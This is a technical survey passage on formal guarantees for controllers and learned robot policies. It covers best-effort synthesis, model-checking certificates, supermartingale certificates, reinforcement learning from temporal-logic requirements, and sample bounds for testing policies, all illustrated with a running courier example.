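A best-effort strategy always exists. In the one-try door example, we can find one by starting with any strategy and switching whenever another strictly dominates it. Each switch enlarges the set of behaviors against which the robot succeeds, so with finitely many strategies the switching must stop, and it stops at a best-effort strategy. Requirements about long or endless runs allow infinitely many strategies, so this argument is not enough to prove the theorem. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, credit the theorem to Berwanger's 2007 work and a later paper of their own.

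The improvement argument can fail in infinite games. Pauly, Raskin and Van den Bogaard (2018) point out that in some games with numerical payoffs, a strategy may be neither admissible nor dominated by an admissible one. They study increasing chains of strategies instead.

Aminof and colleagues also showed that computing a best-effort strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete for requirements in temporal logic, including LTLf, the version for finite runs. The running time can grow as fast as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a polynomial in the length of the formula, and the problem is as hard as any in 2EXPTIME. The paper is subtitled "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up" because finding a winning strategy has the same complexity.

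The algorithm's structure explains why the extra computation is small. The algorithm first translates the requirement into an automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and accepts it if the run meets the requirement. This step takes most of the computation because the automaton can be enormous. The algorithm then solves two games on the automaton, one in which the environment is hostile and one in which it cooperates. The final strategy follows the first solution wherever it can force a win and the second everywhere else. A further game handles assumptions about the environment. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) compared three implementations, and the fastest computed best-effort strategies more quickly than leading tools that look only for winning ones.

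A best-effort strategy always exists, so we learn nothing about the robot's chances by finding one. If a builder bricks up both doors, every strategy is best-effort, even staying put, because none can succeed and so none strictly dominates another. We learn more by solving the hostile game to check whether the strategy is also winning. Similarly, knowing that an MDP has an optimal policy for reaching the depot is uninformative unless we also know something about its probability of success, such as a proof that no policy can reach 0.95.

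Calling a robot's strategy best-effort is informative because many strategies are not. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues use this distinction to analyze responsibility. In their example, a robot decides in the morning and again in the afternoon whether to water a plant, without knowing whether it will rain. If the robot never waters the plant and it dies for lack of rain, the robot is responsible in a minimal sense, because watering would have prevented the death. The failure is "inexcusable" if the strategy that would have prevented it also dominates the one the robot used.

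The two-door example shows the difference between these cases. A robot that tries the left door when only the right one is open could have succeeded, but it has an excuse because trying right does not dominate trying left. A robot that stays put while a door is open has no excuse. Like an optimality claim, this distinction can identify avoidable failures but does not reduce the number of failures.

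Best effort can also improve a policy chosen for its worst case. Abate and colleagues give an example with two actions whose probabilities of reaching a reward are ξ and 2ξ, where ξ may lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0 and neither action can reach the reward, so every policy is worst-case optimal. But the second action is better for every other value of ξ, and always taking it is the only best-effort policy.

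Abate and colleagues prove, for a standard class of such models, that some policy is always both optimal in the worst case and best-effort, but ordinary software may not return it. On a slippery grid with 100 states, PRISM's worst-case optimal policy chose the best-effort action in 22% to 90% of states, depending largely on the order in which the model listed the actions. Adding a second computation that broke ties by the best case raised this to 100% and roughly doubled the running time. Breaking ties this way does not change the worst case.

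### When best effort is too hopeful

An admissible strategy can take a gamble that most people would consider foolish. Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024), in *Beyond Winning Strategies*, found this problem in games where each action uses a resource, such as battery charge, and the robot should reach its goal using as little as possible. Suppose the back door is always open but reaching it takes 10 units of charge. The front door takes 1 unit, but the caretaker may keep it locked, and a robot that goes there cannot turn back. Going to the front door is admissible because, when that door is unlocked, no other strategy uses as little charge. A robot that goes there gives up certain success for a chance to save 9 units.

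Without costs, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones whenever a win exists. With costs, a strategy that always reaches the goal can be inadmissible because it wastes charge, and an admissible strategy can fail to reach the goal. Muvvala and colleagues therefore propose admissible winning strategies, which are admissible and also force success from every point where that is possible. They prove that such a strategy always exists, though it may need memory. In one of their grid examples, a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding another agent. With a budget of 12 moves, the robot can force success by going the long way round, and the admissible winning strategy takes that route. With a budget of 5, it can succeed only if the other agent cooperates.

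The repair applies only where the robot can force a win. It cannot do so at Site A, because the bridge and the tunnel may both end in the hazard and a robot that waits never delivers. A robot with an admissible winning strategy for the reach-avoid requirement would still set off, since waiting forever has no chance of success. Muvvala and colleagues leave more risk-averse strategies to future work. Bloem and colleagues instead describe a controller that hands over to a human operator when it can no longer enforce its guarantee, with enough warning and without needless alarms.

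Another remedy is to write the priority of safety into the goal. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) replaces a single requirement with a sequence of increasingly demanding ones. For example, a robot should clean a room and, if possible, also deliver a package. At every point in a run, an adaptive strategy enforces as many tiers as it can and keeps open the chance of meeting as many of the others as possible. If the environment's behavior makes a higher tier enforceable, the strategy enforces it too. Such a strategy always exists, and the computation needed to find it grows only with the square of the number of tiers.

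For the courier, the first tier could be "never enter the hazard zone" and the second "never enter the hazard zone, and reach the depot". At Site A, only waiting enforces the first tier, so an adaptive robot waits. If the site also had a safe crossing behind a gate that a guard might open, the robot would wait for the gate and cross once it opened. A strategy that is only best-effort for the second tier could take the tunnel instead. Every site has an adaptive strategy, just as it has a best-effort one, so a safety case would have to state which tiers the strategy enforces. At Site A, the adaptive strategy enforces only the first, so the robot stays out of the hazard zone and no parcel arrives.

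## How each claim is proved: certificates in probabilistic model checking

The optimum at Site A came from comparing three policies: always bridge, always tunnel and always wait. Listing every policy soon becomes impractical, because a site with 20 states and three actions in each has 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) policies without memory or randomness. Model checkers calculate bounds on the optimum without listing policies. Some also produce a certificate, a small object that lets an independent checker confirm a bound without repeating the whole computation.

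Proving a threshold claim about a given policy requires a lower bound on that policy's satisfaction probability, which depends on a single Markov chain. Proving an optimality claim also requires an upper bound on the satisfaction probability of every allowed policy.

### An upper bound on every policy

Give each state a number between 0 and 1. At Site A, the depot gets 1, the hazard zone gets 0 and the start gets x. The expected value of an action is the average of the numbers of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. If each state's number is at least the expected value of every action available there, no policy can reach the depot from that state with a higher probability than the number. For the start, the condition is

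x ≥ max(0.6, 0.5 + 0.2x, x),

where the three terms belong to the bridge, the tunnel and waiting. With x = 0.63 they are 0.6, 0.626 and 0.63, so the inequality holds and no policy at Site A succeeds with probability above 0.63. With x = 0.61 the tunnel's term is 0.622 and the inequality fails.

The proof is by induction on the number of moves. With no moves, a robot at the start has probability 0 of reaching the depot, which is below 0.63. Suppose that from any state, no policy's chance of reaching the depot within n moves exceeds the number assigned to that state. Then a robot at the start with n + 1 moves has a chance of success no greater than the expected value of its first action, which the inequality limits to 0.63. The bound therefore holds for any number of moves. It also covers policies that use memory or randomness, because the proof does not rule them out.

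The same number proves that the threshold of 0.95 is infeasible at Site A.

### A lower bound on one policy

A robot that always takes the tunnel has only one action at the start, so we reverse the inequality and check x ≤ 0.5 + 0.2x. With x = 0.62 the right-hand side is 0.624, so the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.62. The optimum is at most 0.63, so the robot is within 0.01 of it. This proof does not require knowing that the robot's satisfaction probability and the optimum are both exactly 0.625.

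It is tempting to reverse the inequality for the whole MDP too, and conclude that some policy reaches x whenever

x ≤ max(0.6, 0.5 + 0.2x, x).

With x = 0.9 the three terms are 0.6, 0.68 and 0.9, so the inequality holds, although no policy succeeds with probability above 0.625. This happens because the waiting action's expected value is whatever number we assign to the start, so every number from 0 to 1 passes the test.

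Replacing the inequality with an equals sign gives the Bellman equation, which Baier and colleagues use in their survey to characterize the optimum. Every number from 0.625 to 1 solves this equation at Site A, but only the smallest is the optimum. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) calls the other solutions spurious fixed points and excludes them from lower-bound proofs with an extra condition about progress towards the target.

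For this condition, each state also gets a rank, which is a whole number or infinity. The depot has rank 0. The rank of any other state must be at least one more than the smallest rank among the states that the policy's action there may lead to. Every state with a value above 0 must have a finite rank, which guarantees that the policy has some path from that state to the depot.

The tunnel robot passes with rank 1 at the start, because one attempt may lead straight to the depot. The hazard zone has infinite rank, which is allowed because its value is 0. For a robot that always waits, the rank of the start would have to be at least one more than itself, so the rank must be infinite. The start's value must therefore be 0, which is its true satisfaction probability.

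The certificate doesn't have to specify the policy. A checker can restrict itself to actions whose expected value is at least the number given to the state. At 0.9, only waiting qualifies, so the rank is infinite and the checker rejects the certificate. At 0.62, the tunnel and waiting both qualify, and the tunnel gives a finite rank, so the checker accepts the certificate.

For a pure safety requirement such as "never enter the hazard zone", the upper bound can instead be wrong. A robot that always waits meets this requirement with probability 1, but 0 also satisfies the waiting inequality x ≥ x, so it would wrongly pass as an upper bound on that probability.

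A lower bound can sometimes cover every policy. If the robot is not allowed to wait, 0.6 satisfies x ≤ min(0.6, 0.5 + 0.2x), and the start has a finite rank whichever action the robot takes. So every policy succeeds with probability at least 0.6. Someone who needs only that threshold can approve a learned policy without examining its network.

### Checking the model checker

Chatterjee and colleagues designed their certificates because model checkers are complicated programs that can give wrong answers. The causes they list are ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in other software that the model checker calls.

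They use interval iteration to show how rounding causes trouble. The method starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, and repeatedly replaces each bound with the largest expected value that bound gives. At Site A, the waiting action would keep the upper bound at 1 forever. The method therefore first merges each end component, a set of states in which a policy can keep the run forever, into a single state. Here, that only removes the waiting action.

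| Round | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.624 | 0.628 |

With exact arithmetic, every row gives a valid pair of bounds. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds each result, and even a tiny error can break an inequality. Chatterjee and colleagues round lower values down and upper values up. They also move each value only part of the way towards its replacement, which makes rounding errors less likely to break an inequality. A slower, exact algorithm avoids rounding.

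They added both approaches to the model checker Storm and used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that any certificate meeting their conditions gives true bounds. They then used this proof to generate a separate checker that calculates with exact fractions. The proof does not cover the software that builds the MDP from its written description. If that software mistakenly used the tunnel's probabilities for the bridge, the checker could confirm a bound that is correct for the tunnel but may be wrong for the bridge.

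In the experiments, Storm had to find lower and upper bounds that differed by at most about one part in a million in every state, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. Together, the exact algorithm and the best version of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances. Producing a certificate usually multiplied the running time by at most 2 for the exact algorithm and by 1.5 to 4 for interval iteration. Storm usually certified models with up to 100,000 states within a minute, but usually ran out of time on models with more than ten million. The separate checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. Checking certificates also helped the researchers find bugs in their additions to Storm.

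For a maximum-probability query, these certificates give upper and lower bounds on the optimum. To certify how a learned policy compares with the optimum, an engineer also needs a lower bound on the probability in the chain that the policy induces. Checking that bound involves only one action per state, while checking the upper bound on the optimum involves every action in every state.

### Counting actions instead

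Farkas certificates prove the same kinds of bounds in another way, which comes from linear programming. Let b and t be the expected number of times per run that the courier takes the bridge and the tunnel. It begins at the start once, and each tunnel attempt brings it back with probability 0.2. It cannot leave the start more often than it arrives there, so b + t ≤ 1 + 0.2t. Waiting drops out, because each wait adds one departure and one return. Some policy reaches the depot with probability at least p exactly when there are numbers b and t, neither negative, such that

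b + 0.8t ≤ 1 and 0.6b + 0.5t ≥ p.

For p = 0.62 we can take b = 0 and t = 1.25. The first expression is then 1 and the second is 0.625. These values of b and t are the counts for the robot that always takes the tunnel, which makes 1.25 attempts per run on average. This proof needs no ranks, because waiting adds nothing to the expected number of arrivals at the depot.

For p = 0.95 no such counts exist, and a single number proves it. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.63 gives

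0.63b + 0.504t ≤ 0.63.

The left-hand side is at least 0.6b + 0.5t, so no policy's satisfaction probability can exceed 0.63. The multiplier is the number we gave the start in the earlier upper-bound proof. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of this kind has no solution. So if some policy meets a threshold, a set of counts proves it, and if none does, a set of multipliers proves that.

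*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) extends these certificates to several requirements at once and uses them to find a small part of an MDP that is enough to prove a threshold. If some policy meets the threshold even when the other states are deleted and any move to a deleted state counts as a failure, then some policy meets it in the full model. For one setting of a network protocol, the model had 14,727 states, and a part with 0.6% of them was enough.

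An upper bound on every policy that is proved after such deletions isn't guaranteed to hold in the full model, because a better route might run through a deleted state, as the tunnel does at Site A. A threshold claim therefore needs an accurate model of only the states and actions the proof uses, while an optimality claim also needs an accurate model of the alternatives.

### Several requirements at once

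Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz describe a system that must reach its goal in at least 90% of runs and make an error in no more than 20%. The courier's task was similar, since its operator limited the probability of entering the hazard zone to 0.05 and asked for as many deliveries as possible. Under the best policy, the courier sometimes tried the tunnel and otherwise waited forever.

To certify that policy, let w be the probability that the robot decides to wait forever. The counts must satisfy b + 0.8t + w ≤ 1. The robot then delivers with probability 0.6b + 0.5t, and stays out of the hazard zone with probability 0.6b + 0.5t + w. With b = 0, t = 1/6 and w = 13/15, it delivers with probability 0.083 and stays out of the hazard zone with probability 0.95.

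To prove that no policy within the limit delivers more often, give deliveries a weight of 0.6 and staying out of the hazard zone a weight of 1. Every policy's weighted total is

0.6(0.6b + 0.5t) + (0.6b + 0.5t + w) = 0.96b + 0.8t + w ≤ 1.

If a policy stays out of the hazard zone with probability at least 0.95, at most 0.05 of the total is left for deliveries, so its delivery probability is at most 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083. Together, the two certificates give the operator an absolute guarantee that the policy keeps to a fixed limit on the hazard, and a relative guarantee that no other policy within that limit is more likely to deliver.

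In general, such a policy may need to choose at random, when it enters an end component, whether to stay there forever. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz show how to build such a policy with two memory settings, "stay" and "leave". In their experiments, solving the linear program for a certificate took less than two seconds on average for every model, although preparing the program sometimes took over a minute.

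Some requirements concern endless runs, such as the requirement that the office robot keep returning to two offices. These requirements belong to a general class called ω-regular. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) certifies them by first identifying the end components in which a robot can meet each combination of requirements. This reduces the problem to a question about the probability of reaching those components.

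To prove that some policy meets the thresholds, the certificate includes suitable end components, with two numbers for each state that show the robot can travel from it to a common reference state and back. To prove that every policy falls short, the certificate must instead show that other end components cannot satisfy particular combinations of requirements. This is harder because deciding whether a suitable component exists is NP-complete, so proofs that none exists probably cannot always be short. The paper's proofs can grow exponentially with the number of requirements. Still, many of the 165 queries the researchers tested took at most twice as long with certificates as without, though a few took much longer.

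A certificate can also cover many policies at once, which is useful for a robot that has to change its plans while running. Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, study MDPs in which an opponent makes some of the choices. Their certificates describe which actions a robot may take in each state, and any policy that follows these rules meets a stated threshold whatever the opponent does. They search for such certificates with a heuristic. They also give a separate version that allows only policies that are optimal from every state, and always allows at least one.

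### Neural-network policies in continuous spaces

A network that steers a real robot usually works with continuous quantities such as position and speed. The model then has infinitely many states, so a certificate cannot list a number for each one. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use a function V of the state instead, which they call a reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove that a policy reaches its target safely with probability at least p, the function must meet four conditions:

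- V is at least 0 everywhere;
- V is at most 1 in every initial state;
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state;
- outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), the policy's next step lowers V on average by at least some fixed amount ε > 0.

For p = 0.95, the level 1/(1 − p) is 20. A quantity that starts at 1 or less, never becomes negative and never rises on average reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. The fixed decrease prevents the run from staying below that level forever without reaching the target. The robot therefore reaches its target safely with probability at least 0.95.

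The conditions also apply to the courier. To show that the tunnel robot succeeds with probability at least 0.6, let V be 0 at the depot, 1 at the start and 2.6 in the hazard zone, where the conditions require at least 2.5. After one attempt at the tunnel, the average of V is 0.3 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.98, which is 0.02 below its value at the start. A robot that waits leaves V at 1, so it fails the last condition. That condition rules out waiting here, as the ranks did in the finite model.

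If V is only required not to increase on average, it is a stochastic barrier function, which proves that the robot stays out of unsafe states but not that it reaches its destination. A robot that always waits passes this weaker test because it stays out of unsafe states.

Žikelić and colleagues represent V with a second neural network. Their method can train this network alongside the policy or use it to check an already trained policy. They require the system to be Lipschitz continuous, which limits how much its behavior can differ between nearby states, so checks on a fine grid can also cover the points in between.

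All four conditions concern only what happens under the policy being certified. If a site manager added a much better route, the function would still be valid with the same p, so it gives no information about the optimum.

The certified p may also be well below the policy's actual satisfaction probability. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) proves that these functions imply a strictly higher probability than the original theorem stated. In an example from *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026), a point starts between 2 and 3 on a line and has to reach 90. At each step the policy moves it forward by 0.6, a drift adds at least 0.25, and noise takes away at most 0.75. The point therefore moves forward by at least 0.1 every step and is certain to arrive, but the certificate establishes only a probability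 of at least 0.9.

This gap matters when designers train a policy to maximize its certified bound. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, also from 2023, describes such a method and notes that it supports no claim of global optimality. Suppose one controller succeeds with probability 0.99 but its certificate proves only 0.93, while another succeeds with probability 0.96 and its certificate proves 0.95. The method would rank the second controller higher. That ranking is sensible for someone who has to demonstrate 0.95, even though the first controller succeeds more often.

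Proving an upper bound on the optimum in a continuous space requires a function that works for every action. Mallik and Žikelić define such "demonic" certificates, whose bounds hold for all policies without memory or randomness. For example, a demonic barrier function can prove that every such policy misses the target with at least a given probability, which puts an upper bound on the best such policy's probability of reaching it.

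The earlier upper bound for Site A fits this form. Dividing its three numbers by 0.63 gives a function with value 1 at the start, 0 in the hazard zone and about 1.59 at the depot. None of the three actions (bridge, tunnel or waiting) raises the function's expected value, so every policy misses the depot with probability at least 0.37. For a robot that can move at any speed in any direction, this check would have to cover every combination of speed and direction at every point in the space.

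## What can be guaranteed about a policy learned from data

A checker can confirm the tunnel's bound at Site A only because someone supplied the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Robots usually arrive at a site without such numbers. A learner can estimate them from experience, or ignore them and adjust its policy directly. Either way, its experience may have been unrepresentative, so a guarantee based on data needs a confidence level as well as a probability of success.

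### Turning a requirement into a reward

Reinforcement learning maximizes reward, so designers first have to express the requirement as a reward. They usually translate the requirement into an automaton, as in best-effort synthesis. For the courier, the automaton needs three states: "under way", "delivered" and "failed". The learner then tracks the robot's position and the automaton's state, and receives a reward whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, here "delivered".

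Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, chose the rewards so that they add up to a probability. Their scheme uses two discount factors, numbers slightly below 1 that shrink later rewards. In an accepting state, the learner receives 1 − γ_B and multiplies everything that comes later by γ_B. Elsewhere it receives nothing and multiplies by γ. A run that stays in an accepting state forever earns

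(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1.

A courier that reaches the depot after n moves therefore earns γⁿ, and one that never arrives earns 0. If γ is close to 1, the expected reward is close to the satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that this holds for every requirement in linear temporal logic, provided that 1 − γ shrinks faster than 1 − γ_B. They also prove that when γ is above some threshold less than 1, the policy with the highest expected reward has the highest satisfaction probability.

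At Site A, always taking the bridge earns 0.6γ on average, and always taking the tunnel earns 0.5γ/(1 − 0.2γ).

| γ | Always bridge | Always tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
| 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.549 |
| 0.99 | 0.594 | 0.617 |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 0.600 | 0.625 |

The tunnel earns more than the bridge only if γ is above 5/6. With γ = 0.8, a learner that maximizes its reward perfectly takes the bridge, because the tunnel's second and third attempts come too late to count for much.

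The necessary discount factor depends on the site. If the bridge succeeded with probability 0.624 instead of 0.6, γ would have to exceed 0.993. The proof by Bozkurt and colleagues uses the smallest nonzero difference between any two policies' satisfaction probabilities, and requires each policy's reward to be within half that difference of its satisfaction probability. A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities doesn't know this difference either.

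A wrong choice between two nearly equal policies does little harm, but a discount factor that is too low can also cause a large loss. Suppose a site has the bridge and a safe gate that opens with probability 0.001 each time the robot tries it. A robot that keeps trying will get through the gate with probability 1. With γ = 0.99, however, its expected discounted reward is only 0.09, compared with 0.594 for the bridge. The learner would therefore choose the bridge, reducing the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.6.

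*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) gives explicit formulas for a sufficient discount factor and a cap on the reward. The formulas use quantities such as the expected number of non-accepting states a run visits before it settles into success. Designers can bound these quantities if they know the number of states and the smallest nonzero transition probability, so they still need some knowledge of the site. In one test environment, the formulas gave a discount factor of 0.95. The learner found the optimal policy with 0.99 and 0.995, but not with 0.9.

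Even with a suitable discount factor, the standard guarantee for Q-learning, which both papers use, is that it converges to the optimal policy if it tries every action in every state infinitely often. This guarantee doesn't establish how good the policy is when training stops. Shao and Kwiatkowska knew the transition probabilities of their test environments, so they could calculate each learned policy's satisfaction probability with the model checker PRISM.

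### "Satisfying" a requirement

Some papers use "satisfy" in a much weaker sense than a safety engineer would. In *Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic Specifications using Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) count a requirement as satisfied if the policy meets it with any probability above zero. They prove that, with suitable rewards and a high enough discount factor, the reward-optimal policy satisfies the requirement wherever some policy can. The bridge robot at Site A meets this standard, and so would a robot that succeeded once in a million runs. The guarantee is therefore too weak to be a useful threshold claim. It is not an optimality claim either, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it does not promise the maximum probability.

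Their theorem also covers only models with finitely many states, but in their experiments they trained neural networks to steer a simulated car through continuous space. When the car had to visit four regions in order, the policy trained with their method succeeded from 63.3% of 30 starting positions, compared with 13.3% for the standard training method.

Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction*, aim for the highest probability of meeting the requirement that any policy can achieve. They assume that this probability is above 0, which still allows sites where it is 0.01.

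### How much data an optimality claim needs

No learner can try every action infinitely often, so a practical guarantee has to hold after finitely many samples. The standard one is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses an additive margin ε and an error probability δ, and the algorithm must return a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

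*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved that such an algorithm exists for a temporal-logic requirement if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run meets the requirement. "Reach the depot within ten moves" satisfies this condition. "Eventually reach the depot" and "never enter the hazard zone" do not, because a robot that has not yet reached the depot or entered the zone might still do so later.

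The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. Each can be pictured as a gate with two levers, with the good lever on the left in one environment and on the right in the other. Each pull of the good lever opens the gate with probability p, and each pull of the bad lever locks it forever with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. Always pulling the good lever eventually opens the gate with probability 1, and always pulling the bad one never opens it.

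Until a pull has an effect, the learner has no evidence about which lever is good. The probability that N pulls all have no effect is (1 − p)ᴺ. In that case, whatever rule the learner uses to choose a policy, it is right with probability at most one half in at least one of the two environments. To keep its probability of error below δ in both, it needs

½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, that means at least 230 pulls if p is 0.01 and about 23,000 if p is 0.0001. The number grows without limit as p approaches 0, even though the site has no more states or actions. If p is unknown, there is no way to tell when the learner has enough data. The result holds even if the learner can restart at any time and sample any action in any state. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on environments of this kind, the number of samples needed for a reliable result rose steeply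 as p fell.

A deadline removes the difficulty. Suppose the robot has only 100 pulls and p is 0.0001. Even if it always pulls the good lever, it opens the gate with probability 0.00995, so a robot that always pulls the bad lever is within 0.01 of the optimum. The optimality claim is easy to establish here because no policy is likely to open the gate.

The theorem rules out a sample budget that depends only on ε, δ and the size of the model, but it doesn't prevent a learner from finding the best policy at a particular site. Yang and colleagues list several ways around it, including requirements with a deadline, a modified logic in which later events count for less, and extra knowledge of the environment. An algorithm can also report the smallest margin its data support. That margin doesn't overstate the guarantee, but it can be as large as 1 and so may be uninformative.

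### The recurrence time

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, obtain a guarantee for requirements without a deadline by adding one quantity, the ε-recurrence time, to the sample budget. Under a fixed policy, every run eventually settles into a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. For example, a tunnel robot at Site A settles in the depot or the hazard zone. The ε-recurrence time of a policy is the smallest number of moves in which a run has probability at least 1 − ε of visiting every state of such a group twice. The ε-recurrence time of an MDP, T, is the largest such number over all policies without memory or randomness.

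With ε = 0.05, the recurrence time T at Site A is three moves. A tunnel robot reaches the depot or the hazard zone within two moves with probability 0.96, and the second visit takes one more move. At the gate with two levers, T is about 300 if p is 0.01 and about 30,000 if p is 0.0001. The recurrence time therefore measures difficulty that the numbers of states and actions do not measure.

The algorithm builds a model of the site as it explores. It treats an action in a given state as known once it has tried it k times, and then uses the observed frequencies as probabilities. It assumes that every unknown action leads to certain success. This makes it explore, because the best policy in the model favors actions it has not yet tried k times. After each run of T moves, the algorithm updates the model and computes a new policy. It stops when the policy can reach only known actions within T moves.

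If N is the number of states and K the number of actions, a sufficient number of tries is

k = ln(2NK/δ) · (NT)²/(2ε²), rounded up.

Perez and colleagues prove that the final policy is then within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. Getting within 0.05 of the optimum at Site A with 95% confidence requires ε = 1/120. Since T is four moves, the formula gives about 6.1 million tries of each action. Much less data would probably be enough. In a test with 12 states, the guarantee only put the policy within 0.3 of the optimum, but the researchers never saw a run return a suboptimal policy.

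The user has to supply T. Someone who knows only the number of states and the smallest nonzero transition probability can calculate an upper bound on T, but at Site A that bound is about 2,756 moves instead of three. Since k grows with the square of T, using this bound would make k far larger.

The learned model also supports a threshold claim. By the same analysis, the satisfaction probability calculated in that model is within 3ε of the policy's true satisfaction probability, with the same confidence. At Site A, the learner would have a nearly optimal policy and good evidence that its satisfaction probability is far below 0.95.

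### Testing one fixed policy

Checking a threshold for a fixed policy can take far less data. Suppose the engineers at Site B have finished training and add a deadline of 50 moves. Each test run then either passes or fails, and if conditions stay the same, the runs are like independent tosses of one biased coin. The engineers don't need to know the number of states, the transition probabilities or anything about the neural network.

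If a policy's failure probability is greater than f, the probability of N runs without a failure is less than (1 − f)ᴺ. For f = 0.05, this bound is 0.051 after 58 runs and 0.048 after 59. So 59 runs without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 0.05. The same calculation gives 299 runs for f = 0.01 and 29,956 for f = 0.0001. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed is 3/f.

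The confidence level describes how often the test would pass an unsafe policy, not the probability that a particular robot is safe. A policy that fails slightly more than 5% of the time passes the 59-run test nearly one time in twenty. If the engineers retrain and retest after each failure, they may well end up with a policy that passed by luck. They should account for all the tests when they state their confidence, or make each test stricter.

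A good policy can also fail the test. The learned policy at Site B has a failure probability of 0.03, well within the limit, but it completes 59 runs without a failure only about 17% of the time. A longer test that tolerates some failures is fairer. If the policy fails 30 times in 1,000 runs, the upper limit at 95% confidence is just over 0.04, so it passes.

These tests give almost no information about the optimum. If a bridge robot succeeds in 600 of 1,000 runs, the engineers have learned about the bridge, but they would have seen the same results whether the tunnel succeeded with probability 0.1 or 0.99. The test gives a lower bound on the optimum, but an upper bound requires data or knowledge about the actions the robot did not take.

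Without a deadline, a test run may end before the outcome is clear. A robot that is still at the start after 50 moves may still reach the depot, and a robot that has avoided the hazard zone so far may enter it later. Suppose 59 runs of 100 moves each support a failure probability of at most 0.05 per 100 moves. A robot that fails at that maximum rate will almost certainly enter the hazard zone within 10,000 moves. Knowing the recurrence time T helps here too, because engineers can make each test run long enough to show where the robot will settle.

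The result also depends on the conditions staying the same. Test runs in dry weather provide no bound for icy conditions, and runs from one starting point provide none for another. Retraining creates a new policy, and the old test results do not automatically apply to it.

### When the policy changes after testing

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, carry test results over from one policy to another that behaves similarly. They begin with a base policy that chooses its actions at random according to known probabilities, and use test runs to bound its failure probability. A new policy may then make any action in any state at most α times as likely as the base policy does. If a run has at most T moves and the environment is unchanged, the new policy's failure probability is at most

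ε_base · αᵀ,

where ε_base is the bound for the base policy.

The probability of a run is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for their outcomes. The environment's probabilities stay the same, and each of the policy's T probabilities grows by at most a factor of α. Every failing run therefore becomes at most αᵀ times as likely, and so does failure overall.

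In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs gave an upper bound of 0.009 on the base policy's probability of failure, with 99.99999% confidence. Cloete and colleagues then let the robot depart from that policy to reach the goal faster. With runs of at most 21 moves, the bound rose to about 0.1 at α = 1.12 and reached 1 near α = 1.25, where it allows any probability of failure. At α = 1.12, successful runs were only 2.1% shorter on average.

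With these numbers, keeping the failure probability below 0.05 requires an α of at most 1.085. With 100 moves instead of 21 and the same base bound, the limit falls to 1.017. The method also cannot introduce an action that the base policy never takes, because any multiple of zero is zero.

The bound was very pessimistic in practice. Cloete and colleagues tested the new policies in 1,000 runs for each value of α, and the results supported a failure probability of at most about 0.025 for values up to α = 1.25. When they trained the new policy with the limit on α in place, the tests supported about the same figure even at α = 100. But these tests required driving the robot with the new policy, whereas the formula gives a bound before anyone takes that risk.

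In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use test runs to choose what a policy trains on next. After training a policy, they sample 1,000 runs and make a cautious and a generous estimate of the region of states from which it behaves safely. A generative network produces states between the two estimates, and the policy trains further on situations that lead to those states. Prashant and Easwaran then calculate new lower and upper bounds on the probability of violating the safety constraint.

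| Simulated task | Bounds on violation before | After further training on generated states | After the same amount of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
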